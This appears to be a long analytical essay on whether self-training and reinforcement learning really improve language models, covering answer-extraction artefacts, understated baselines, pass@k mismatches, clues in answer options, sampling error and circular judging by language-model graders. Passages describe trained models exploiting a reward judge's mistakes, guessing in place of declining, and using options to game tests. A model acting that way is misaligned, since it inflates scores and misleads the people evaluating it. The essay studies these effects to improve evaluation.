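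A length limit can cut off a reply before it reaches the answer. Base models are especially prone to this because many have not learned when to stop. In Lyu's main experiment, which allowed 2,048 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B ran to the limit on almost every question. Training that only shortens replies can therefore raise the score.

The rule for extracting answers can matter more than either. Lyu asked Qwen2.5-7B and its trained version 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test. On a question about a runner's speed, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model put the letter B in a box. Both answers were correct, but a program that reads only boxed answers marked only the trained model's as correct. Lyu then marked the same replies with four published programs and one written for the study.

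| Where the program looks for the answer | Gain from training (points) |
|---|---|
| Only in the last box (two programs) | +30.6 |
| In a box or an explicit statement in the text (Lyu's program) | +9.8 |
| In a box first, then for letters in the text (Qwen2.5-Math's program) | +1.0 |
| On a line beginning "Answer:" (OpenAI's simple-evals) | −1.8 |

The smallest positive figure may be the most accurate. Lyu's program missed many answers that the base model had written as a full option on a separate line. When language models read the replies to a sample of 80 questions instead, the two models being compared had the same measured accuracy.

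Across 46 comparisons on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, the average gain was 22.5 points when measured with the published programs and 4.0 points with Lyu's program. By this measure, 82% of the gain came from answer format (95% confidence interval 77% to 87%). The estimate was 77% when language models read 2,720 of the replies without access to the answer key or the name of the model that wrote each reply, but no person checked the replies.

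The 82% is a poor guide to other models. Nearly all of it comes from programs that look in the box first, which their developers do not use on these three tests. The share was 56% with Qwen2.5-Math's program. All four pairs behind the 82% started from 7-billion-parameter models. The share was only about 2% for a 32-billion-parameter model from another project, whose base version already used the box when asked.

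None of these models was self-trained, but self-training can create the same effect. A majority-vote reward can count only answers that a program has extracted, so it favours answers in a format the program can extract, as well as common answers. This could even lower scores on an expert-written test. A model that has learned to put a letter in a box may lose marks on MMLU-Pro, whose program looks for a set phrase instead.

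### Controls that separate format from ability

Researchers can detect a change in answer format without retraining by regrading both models' saved replies with a more lenient program. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) did this after training models on GSM8K. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13 points when only answers in the trained format counted, but by 3 points when other formats also counted, so most of what transferred from GSM8K to MATH-500 was the format.

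Reporting the score alongside the share of replies that were readable also helps, but accuracy among those replies can mislead. If a base model fails to finish the hard questions, its readable answers come mostly from easy ones. A trained model that also finishes the hard questions may solve more problems but have lower accuracy among its readable answers. Comparing the two models only on questions that both answered avoids this problem.

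As another control, researchers can test the base model with a few worked examples in the prompt, a higher length limit and the developer's recommended sampling settings. If the self-trained model still scores higher, format is a less likely explanation. Researchers can also train a separate copy of the base model with a reward for format alone. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, a format reward raised the MATH-500 score by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 for a reward based on correct answers, so a self-training study without this control could mistake a large format effect for better reasoning.

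Another way to remove format effects is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters, as in the original MMLU procedure. But with this method the model can't reason in writing before it chooses, so a real improvement in reasoning can be missed.

### Seven papers with low starting scores

When a base model loses marks for answer format, later training looks more effective than it is. In May 2025, Chandak and colleagues argued in an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, that most of seven popular reinforcement-learning papers had under-reported their base models' scores. They compared each paper's figure for the base model with the developer's figure or a standardised evaluation. In several cases, the trained model scored below the properly measured base model.

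Four of the seven papers used self-generated rewards, going by the list in Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a secondary summary of the essay. Three rewarded confidence and one rewarded agreement among answers. For one confidence method, according to the summary, the base model had failed to follow the required answer format on GSM8K, and it scored higher than the trained model with the usual boxed-answer format. For another, the base model already matched the trained one when the prompt included worked examples. Other alleged faults include setting the sampling temperature, which controls how random each token choice is, to values that lower the base model's score.

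The clearest correction is to *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues' experiment with random and wrong rewards. It reported a base score of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while the essay gives 64.3% from the standardised evaluation. Two other projects reported 64.8% and 63.6%. The last column below subtracts 64.3%, instead of 49.4%, from the same final scores.

| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
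|---|---|---|---|
| True-answer | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Majority-vote | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Wrong-answer | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Format | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The corrected gains are much smaller, but the differences between rewards stay the same. The model trained with majority-vote rewards still scores 5.7 points above the one trained with random rewards, whichever base score is right. A low baseline inflates the measured gain from training, but it doesn't affect a comparison between two trained models scored the same way. This is another reason to include a random-reward control.

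A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, pointed out a weakness in the correction: it takes the base scores from one evaluation and the trained scores from another. If the better evaluation added 15 points to every model, the original gains would stand. The essay's authors replied that they would have preferred to test all the models in one set-up, but knew of no trained models released with the papers. They also accepted a milder conclusion, that the papers give too little evidence to be confident in their claims. I think the true gains lie between the two columns, probably nearer the smaller figures, because the trained models had already learned to give readable answers, so a better evaluation would raise their scores less.

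*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes the essay as an attempted replication. This overstates its strength, because the essay compared published scores and involved no training. The paper also cites a review from another field, which found that 60 of 76 papers claiming that machine learning solved partial differential equations faster than older numerical methods had under-reported how well the older methods perform.

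Shao and colleagues' later work supports part of the criticism. Their follow-up page, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that Qwen scored 19.4 points higher with an irrelevant prompt than with its default prompt. If the default prompt gave the original 49.4%, Qwen reached 68.8% with the irrelevant prompt and no training, only 2 points below the random-reward run. In a 2026 conference summary, they advise readers to interpret large gains carefully and recommend testing several model families with spurious rewards as a control.

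### Unequal attempts and fewer refusals

A reported gain can also come from unequal numbers of attempts. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) criticises papers that report pass@k for a trained model but give the base model far fewer tries. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in eight tries (pass@8) is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. Comparing this pass@8 with the same model's pass@1 would show a gain of 64 points without any training.

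The reanalysis compared 14 published scores of trained models with new measurements that used the same verifier and matched settings, and averaged 32 single attempts.

| Trained model | Test | Reported | Standardised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.70 | 30.94 | +15.76 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.33 | 31.46 | +7.87 |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 72.60 | 66.46 | +6.14 |
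| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.00 | 51.56 | −1.56 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | AMC 2023 | 79.29 | 85.70 | −6.41 |

Eight of the 14 reported scores were too high by this standard and six were too low, so the errors did not all favour the developers. On AIME 2024, however, six of the seven reported scores were higher than the new ones. These corrections apply to the trained models' scores, and calculating a corrected gain also requires measuring the base model in the same way.

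A trained model may also stop declining to answer. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 without an extractable answer, while a reinforcement-trained model of the same family and size left only 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was nearly the same, at 17.4% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 17.1% for the reinforcement-trained model.

Reinforcement learning cannot explain most of this case, because a third model of the same size, trained on worked solutions without reinforcement learning, left only 76 questions unanswered. An increase in attempts can also accompany a real improvement. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions unanswered and scored 34.6% on the shared questions, while the instruction-trained DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and scored 27.5%.

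Most expert-written tests do not penalise wrong answers, so guessing raises a model's score. If a base model declines 20% of the questions on a four-option test and the trained model guesses on all of them, the score rises by 5 points on average. On a ten-option test it rises by 2. MMLU-Pro's program largely removes this advantage by guessing whenever the model gives no answer. Confident guesses may be worse than refusals for a person who relies on the model, so Tu and colleagues ask researchers to report refusal rates and accuracy on the questions both models answered, alongside the score.

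### What the answer options give away

Even when a model's answer is readable and the comparison is fair, the model may not have done the reasoning that the question was written to test. Zhang and Nguyen point out in *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks* that multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU check only the final answer. Suppose a question asks which number satisfies x³ − 4x = 15 and offers 2, 3, 4 and 5. A student who can't solve a cubic equation can still try each number and find that 3 works, because 27 − 12 = 15. In a physics question, a student can immediately rule out options with the wrong units. Eliminating six of ten options raises the chance of a correct guess from 10% to 25%.

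A model can sometimes choose the right answer to a multiple-choice question from the options alone. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), three of whom also wrote the essay on baselines, trained Qwen3-4B to do this without seeing the question. They trained it on a benchmark's training set where one existed, and otherwise on half of the test, then scored it on questions kept out of training.

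| Test | Random guessing | Options only, after training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

Without the questions, the model did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro has more answer options. This is probably because GPT-4-Turbo wrote most of the wrong options, which differ in style or content from the right ones. The extra options therefore made random guessing harder but gave a trained classifier more clues to the right answer. The design of GPQA included explicit steps to prevent such shortcuts.

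The 41% shows that the options contain clues. It doesn't show that models ordinarily use them, because the classifier had practised on options from the same source. Without that practice, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A simple model shows what this could do to a measured gain. Let k be the share of questions that a model can solve properly and s its success rate on the rest through clues and guessing:

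score = k + (1 − k)s

With s fixed at 23%, an increase in k from 40% to 50% raises the score by 7.7 points instead of 10. A constant s therefore hides part of a real gain. If k stays at 40% and s rises from 23% to 30%, the score rises by 4.2 points without any improvement in proper solutions. R-Zero's practice problems have no options, so training on them can hardly give a model GPT-4-Turbo's habits, but it could still lead the model to check options one by one.

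Removing the options tests this directly. In answer matching, the model receives only the question and writes its own answer. A second language model then checks whether that answer means the same as the one in the key. Checking for a match is easier than judging correctness without the key, because the second model doesn't need to solve the problem.

Chandak and colleagues first tried this on the hardest level of MATH, where a program can check free answers reliably. They measured agreement with

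π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Multiple-choice marking of Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.26, and in 85% of the disagreements the model received credit for a problem it could not solve without options. Answer matching reached 0.97 with a matcher of only 1.7 billion parameters. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.72 when it judged answers without the answer key and 0.98 with it.

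For MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, where no such program exists, people graded the free answers. Grades from recent matching models agreed with the human grades about as well as the human graders agreed with one another, while multiple-choice results agreed poorly with the human grades. In one MMLU-Pro example, DeepSeek-V3 chose the right option but answered wrongly when given the question without the options. With free answers, some models also changed rank, and tests that had seemed close to saturated showed more room for improvement.

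Answer matching works only for questions that make sense without their options. "Which of the following is true?" has no single correct answer without the options, so the graders' study filtered out such questions. Its results may not hold for them.

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, keeping the answer options but varying when the models saw them. Multiple choice remained a good guide to free-answer performance when models reasoned only before seeing the options. Large models that could also reason after seeing them tended to score well above their free-answer results. The 2026 conference version adds that harder wrong options did not reliably solve the problem. A study of self-training could show the options only after the base and trained models have finished reasoning. If the trained model's gain disappears, it probably came from better use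 of the options.

### Chance and the number of questions

A test uses a limited sample of all the questions its makers could have asked, so a model may do well partly because the sample suits it. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies for this reason. For an accuracy p on n independent questions, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a score of 50% has a standard error of √(0.25 / 198), or about 3.6 points. The last column below gives the smallest gain that would be significant at the 5% level if the base and trained models had answered separate samples of questions.

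| Test | Questions | Standard error at 50% (points) | Smallest significant gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 9.1 | 25.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.6 | 9.9 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| SuperGPQA | 26,529 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

J-Zero's 6.9-point gain on MMLU-Pro is far too large to come from the choice of questions, although a 5-point gain on GPQA Diamond easily could.

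Base and trained models normally answer the same questions, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong show a difference between them. Suppose the trained model gets 20 GPQA Diamond questions right that the base model got wrong, and gets 10 wrong that the base model got right. The net gain is 10 questions, or 5 points.

If training had made no difference, each of these 30 changes would be equally likely to be a win or a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. Thirty tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10, in either direction, about one time in ten, so the two-sided p value of the sign test is about 0.10. With 21 wins and 9 losses, p would be 0.04, so a single question can determine whether the result is significant at the 5% level.

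The same net gain can be strong or weak evidence depending on how many answers changed. A net gain of 10 questions has a p-value of 0.006 if 11 answers went from wrong to right and 1 from right to wrong, but 0.28 if those counts were 40 and 30. Most self-training papers publish only the two scores, so readers can't calculate p. In Yu and colleagues' rerun of R-Zero, for example, the 4B model gained a net 20 questions on GPQA Diamond. Since its base score was close to guessing, many answers probably changed in both directions. If 60 improved and 40 got worse, p is about 0.06. Readers could calculate the actual value if papers published the result for each question, as Chandak and colleagues request.

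### Choosing among checkpoints

These calculations assume that researchers chose the trained model before seeing its test score. If they test several checkpoints and report the best one, chance tends to inflate the reported score.

Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each score has a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 points too high, and the chance that this holds for all ten is 0.933¹⁰, or 50%. So the highest score is at least 1.5 points too high half the time, and the average excess is also about 1.5 points. The base model has only one score, which isn't inflated by selection, so the whole excess counts as a gain from training.

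With GPQA Diamond's standard error of 3.6 points, the average excess would be 5.5 points. In practice, checkpoints from one run answer the same questions and give many of the same answers, so their errors tend to be correlated. If the correlation is r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.8, it falls to about 2.4 points on GPQA Diamond and 0.3 on MMLU-Pro. J-Zero compares checkpoints by their average score over several tests, which also reduces the effect of luck on any one test.

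### Variation between training runs

MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions measure one trained model precisely. They show much less about the training method, because repeating the training would give a different model. The order of the practice questions and the answers the model samples are partly random, and each update affects the next. In majority-vote training, a few different samples early on can change which answer is most common, and therefore which answer the reward reinforces.

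The two kinds of chance combine as

total error = √(variation between runs² + error from the questions²)

Suppose repeated runs differ by a standard deviation of 2 points and the standard error from sampling questions is 0.5 points. The total standard error for one run is then 2.06 points. Averaging four runs on the same test would lower it to 1.12, while using an unlimited number of questions with a single run would lower it only to 2.00.

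Real runs can differ by more than this. In one set of random-reward results from Mao and colleagues, all eight runs from one checkpoint lost accuracy. Of the eight runs from a later checkpoint, three gained accuracy and five lost it, so a single run from that checkpoint could have shown either a gain or a loss. Tu and colleagues estimate that random seeds and sampling settings shift scores on small mathematics tests such as AIME by 3 to 5 points in either direction.

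Tu and colleagues ask for the average and spread of at least three runs. Three runs give a rough idea of the variation, but they cannot establish a small gain. If all three improve, the two-sided sign test gives p = 0.25, and it takes six improvements out of six to bring p below 0.05. The sign test ignores the size of a gain, though, and very large effects need fewer runs. In the same set of results from Mao and colleagues, each checkpoint had only two true-answer runs, so p could not fall below 0.5. But at most of the checkpoints, these runs gained around 80 points or more over the random-reward average, so there is little doubt that the effect is real.

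Self-training usually raises scores by only a few points, so the number of runs matters. With the same 2-point variation between runs, one run scored on all of MMLU-Pro has a total error of about 2.1 points. The average of six runs scored on the same 2,000 questions has a total error of about 1.4 points, although those questions are only a sixth of the test.

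## Whether the scores predict other performance

Repeated runs can show that a self-training method raises a score on an expert-written test. People usually care about the score because they expect it to predict how the model will do elsewhere, such as on other tests, in professional work or in a conversation with a worried patient. Most of the evidence for such predictions comes from comparing different models, and little comes from following one model through training.

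### What test scores have in common

If several tests measure the same ability, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others. Factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed for human tests, estimates the unseen abilities behind a set of scores:

scores = loadings × factors + error

A factor is a number that represents one ability of one model. A loading is how strongly a test score depends on that ability, and the error term covers whatever is specific to the test, such as confusing instructions. If algebra has a loading of 0.9 on a factor and history has a loading of 0.3, a model that is one unit higher on the factor will on average score 0.9 units higher in algebra and 0.3 units higher in history. Psychologists want tests of the same ability to correlate strongly with each other (convergent validity) and less strongly with tests of other abilities (discriminant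 validity). If every test correlates equally with every other, the scores are not evidence of a separate ability in mathematics.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied this method to 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The scores came from 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, one of the tests in J-Zero's results. Across pairs of tasks, the correlation between model rankings averaged 0.64. It was 0.93 for two tasks about looking up the attributes of listed objects, but only 0.11 for a task about sports and one about working out who is lying.

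Large models do better than small ones at almost everything, so some of this agreement may reflect size alone. To remove its effect, Kearns fitted a curve to each task:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(log n − b)))

Here n is the number of parameters, c is the score from guessing, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is how steeply scores rise with size. On a task with two options, the curve starts at 50%, passes 75% when log n equals b, and approaches 100%. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. With the effect of size removed, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so among models of the same size, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on others.

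Earlier researchers had found one dominant factor behind scores like these, and one team called it an "Artificial General Ability". Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected model size. An ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks also gave a dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Kearns then transformed the scores to undo the curve and let each factor depend on the model's size. This analysis gave three sizeable factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first concerned counting and simple parsing, the second sarcasm and everyday causes, and the third keeping track of events over several steps.

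Kearns concludes that including size showed the general factor to be an illusion, but another result in the thesis contradicts this. When Kearns transformed the scores and left size out, the three factors' shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. The transformation therefore caused most of the change in the factors. All three factors also still correlate with size, so the study does not settle whether language models have one general ability or several.

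To test how well the estimated factors predict unseen results, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated the factors from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest-scoring 80% of models on the missing task to estimate how its scores depended on the factors, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error, on the transformed scale, was 3.56 for predictions from model size alone, 1.16 for predictions from the factors, and 1.47 for an older method that has no error term and so treats all variation between scores as signal. Predictions from the factors were more accurate than the older method's on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

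So scores on several tests predict the score on another test of the same kind much better than model size does. But the 19 tasks are very similar, since all are multiple-choice and the program always took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. Kearns warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended questions, and that these puzzles hardly resemble real work.

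Few test makers check whether their scores predict other performance. Bean and colleagues, including Kearns, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. These shares are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

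The review also gives the AIME as an example of a test whose scores can fail to predict other performance. Candidates take it without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score is therefore a poor guide to calculations with large numbers, which language models struggle with.

### Comparing models and changing one model

Scores on different tests can be correlated across language models because the models differ in size, training text and later instruction, which affect many abilities at once. A self-training method may change only one or two abilities, so it could raise a benchmark score without improving the other performance that the score usually predicts. Similarly, taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but a hormone that made a child taller would not teach it any words.

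Suppose a model's test score is its ability plus its skill at giving answers in the expected format, and its performance at work depends on ability alone. Across models, ability and format skill vary independently, with standard deviations of 15 and 3 points. The correlation between test score and performance at work is then 15 / √(15² + 3²), or 0.98. If training raises a model's format skill by 6 points and leaves its ability unchanged, its test score rises by 6 points but its performance at work does not improve. The correlation is high because the models differ mainly in ability, which this training did not change.

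Kearns states that the thesis is observational and cannot show what causes a score. To use exam scores to predict how self-training affects the work, researchers would need to test many pairs of base and self-trained models on both, and find that gains on the exam correlate with gains on the work.

A very small set of this kind exists for J-Zero, which trains a model on scores from a second model called the Judge. Chu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with two sizes of Judge, each with and without updating the Judge.

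| Judge | Judge updated during training | Average on checkable tests | Average on open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| 8 billion parameters | No | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| 8 billion parameters | Yes | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| 3 billion parameters | No | 52.06 | 19.58 |
| 3 billion parameters | Yes | 52.62 | 22.33 |

Every trained model scores higher than the base model on both averages, which is some evidence that gains on checkable questions and on open-ended requests go together. But among the four trained models, the rank correlation between the two averages is zero, and the model with the best open-ended average comes third on the checkable tests. Four results are too few to establish that the two kinds of gain are unrelated, but a developer who picked the training method by its checkable score would have missed the best one for open-ended requests.

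### Final answers and full proofs

In mathematics, experts can check unusually directly what a correct answer implies, because they can mark the argument as well as the result. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the accuracy of final answers is too weak a measure of reasoning, because a model can reach an answer by recalling text, by following an association between words, or by searching through intermediate steps. For example, one MMLU question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Even a careful person could not work out the answer, "appeal to ignorance", without having met the term.

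Recall is enough for someone who needs only the name of the fallacy. Whether a model recalled its answers matters when its score on familiar questions is used to predict success on an unfamiliar problem, where there may be nothing to recall.

The first large gap between language models' scores on answers and on proofs appeared at the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Models already matched top human competitors in contests that ask for a number, but *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reports that when eleven models had to write full proofs, only four scored above 5%. *MathArena* (2025) describes a similar contrast at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer. Two experts marked each proof independently, using a scheme modelled on the official one. The best publicly available model scored below 40%, although the top models did better than the best 1% of human participants on competitions with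 numerical answers.

These comparisons mix two differences, since olympiad problems are also harder than most numerical ones. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, separated them by marking proofs and final answers on the same problems. Their 13 judges were former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or had reached the last stages of selection for it. The judges saw anonymous proofs and marked each as correct or incorrect, 5,062 in all. On about a tenth of the proofs, two judges worked separately and agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability p, then

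0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which gives an error rate of about 5% per judge.

For 112 problems with a numerical answer, Dekoninck and colleagues kept the solutions that ended in the right number and asked the judges whether the argument was valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar accuracy on the final answers, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%.

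*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It reports that Gemini Deep Think, Google's olympiad system, scored 80.0% on olympiad problems with short answers and 65.7% on advanced proofs. The best results from other developers' models were 6.9 points lower on the short answers and 42.4 points lower on the proofs. Google built both the tests and Gemini Deep Think, so the size of its lead needs outside confirmation. Even so, the short-answer scores gave little indication of the much larger gap on proofs.

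Majority-vote training rewards the final answer regardless of the argument. A model could learn to reach the right number more often through a lucky pattern or an unjustified step, and its score would rise even if its proofs had not improved. Researchers could check for this by having experts assess the base and trained models' solutions to the same problems, counting valid proofs as well as right answers.

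Even expert marks on proofs are limited evidence of other performance. Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the competition's president, Gregor Dolinar, said publicly that the organisers could not validate the methods behind such results, including the computing power, any human involvement and whether anyone could reproduce them. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* also quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who arrived at Cambridge with an olympiad gold medal and was in no position to help the research mathematicians there. His remark suggests that a medal does not imply research ability, but it is not evidence of how well current systems do research, which has to be judged from the research itself.

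### Whether models can mark the proofs

Expert marking is slow, so researchers would like language models to do it. In tests by Dekoninck and colleagues, GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 proofs, close to the 90.4% agreement between two people. If the human labels are wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, GPT-5's error rate is about 6%.

Other results are less favourable. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which covers university-level proofs, found model judges more lenient than human experts. The judges avoided giving zero to coherent mathematics, even when it was irrelevant to the problem. They also rewarded invented proofs of impossible theorems and marked down solvers who corrected a false premise. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues' *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026) compared marks from 20 models with expert marks on solutions to the 2025 USA olympiad and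 still found considerable room for improvement. Their method for choosing a mark improved on the best earlier grader by 26.4% on a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements most.

The results conflict partly because the tasks differ. Dekoninck and colleagues asked for a verdict of correct or incorrect, which is easier than choosing a mark on a scale. The level of the mathematics also differs.

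Averages also hide errors in individual marks. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, an automatic grader's average marks for 14 models correlated with the human averages at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The paper still recommends that humans check individual marks. When many models differ widely, a grader can rank them correctly even if it misjudges a fair number of proofs. But a base model and its self-trained version may differ by only a few points, and a grader's leniency towards fluent but faulty arguments could easily account for that difference.

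### Professional tasks and public use

Outside mathematics, professional work can seldom be graded against an answer key. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI asked specialists in 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, to turn their own work into tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. For 220 of these tasks, other specialists in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the expert in 47.6% of the comparisons. Newer models have probably passed that figure.

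Claude's advantage was largely in presentation, such as the layout of documents and slides, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Presentation is part of professional work, but a test that scores only a letter from A to J cannot measure it. Each task in the comparison came with complete instructions and the necessary files, so it did not test the work of finding out what a client needs, which comes first in an ordinary job.

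That missing step was decisive in a randomised study of medical advice, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), led by Andrew Bean, who also led the 445-benchmark review. The researchers gave 1,298 members of the British public short medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them what condition might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use.

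| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The participants with a language model did no better than those without one. Many left out important details when describing the case, and some did not follow a correct suggestion from the model. Neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor trials with simulated patients predicted these failures.

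A model with a high score can still produce poor results if users leave out information or reject its correct answers. Suppose users supply enough information in 70% of conversations, the model names the right condition in 95% of those, and users accept it half the time. Then 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.50, or 33%, of conversations succeed. If self-training raised the model's own success rate from 95% to 100%, the overall rate would rise by less than 2 points. Training the model to ask for missing details might help far more, but a multiple-choice test would probably not measure that improvement.

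The study used models from 2024, and later ones may well ask better questions. Even for later models, though, an exam score cannot show how well a model helps a person who does not know which symptoms matter, because the exam presents a complete case that someone has already written down. Researchers can measure this in a trial with such people.

### Open-ended answers and circular judging

Of the self-training methods, J-Zero has the largest claimed improvement on open-ended requests. It raised the 4B model's average on three tests of such requests from 9.58 to 20.81. About two thirds of that increase comes from AlpacaEval, where the model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo, adjusted for length, rose from 6.2% to 28.6%. Language models judged all three tests. Qwen3.6-27B judged AlpacaEval and the harder requests in a second test, and Google's gemma-4-31B-it judged creative writing. Chu and colleagues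 report no human ratings.

A test of this kind becomes circular if its judge resembles the judge that supplied the reward. Every judge makes mistakes, such as favouring confident wording. Training raises whatever the training judge rewards, including its mistakes. A test judge with the same mistakes then counts their effects as improvement:

measured gain = gain in quality + s × gain from pleasing the training judge's mistakes

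Here s is the extent to which the two judges make the same mistakes. Suppose training adds 2 points of real quality and 8 points that come only from exploiting the training judge's mistakes. The measured gain is 10 points if the test uses the same judge (s = 1), 6 if the judges share half their mistakes, and 2 if they share none. Scoring the base model with the same test judge does not cancel the error, because only the trained model has learned to exploit that kind of judge.

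Chu and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this problem. Their training Judge, Skywork-Reward-V2, is derived from Meta's Llama, while the test judges come from the Qwen and Gemma families. This does not make s zero, though, because developers train many judges on similar human preferences. On a separate test of judges, the updated Judge's accuracy at preferring a sound answer in plain style over a worse one in elaborate style rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. This is reassuring, because accuracy should have fallen if the Judge had drifted towards rewarding elaborate style.

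The model that grades the test answers can also be related to the model that wrote them, as when Qwen3.6 grades answers from a trained Qwen3 model. Dekoninck and colleagues measured how often four models' verdicts on proofs agreed with human verdicts.

| Judge | Agreement on its own proofs | Average agreement on the other three models' proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 86.4% |
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 84.7% |
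| o3 | 76.9% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 84.4% | 80.3% |

Three of the four models were worse at judging their own proofs, perhaps because a model that makes a mistake in a proof tends to accept the same mistake when judging one. The Qwen model was the exception, so these figures do not establish that a Qwen judge favoured J-Zero. The creative writing scores offer a partial check because Gemma marked them, and J-Zero's 4B score rose from 20.8 to 30.4. With the Llama model, which had already learned to follow instructions, the open-ended average rose only from 16.97 to 17.32.

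A model's judgements of its own answers can still be informative. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each of a set of hard problems and compare them in pairs. Human judges marked 47% of the proofs it ranked first as correct, against 26% of its proofs in general. The experiment involved no training, but it shows that such preferences can agree with expert opinion well enough to be useful as a reward.

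Developers measured the gains they report for R-Zero, SPICE and J-Zero with answer keys, programs and language-model judges. None of these figures comes from experts comparing a self-trained model with its base model without knowing which was which. For such a comparison, specialists could write 200 new requests from their own work, receive both models' answers in random order, and choose the better one. If the two models were equally good, each would win about half the time, and the trained model would be unlikely to win 57% or more by chance. The comparison should also include a second model trained with random rewards, since experts may prefer an answer merely because it is complete and easy to read.
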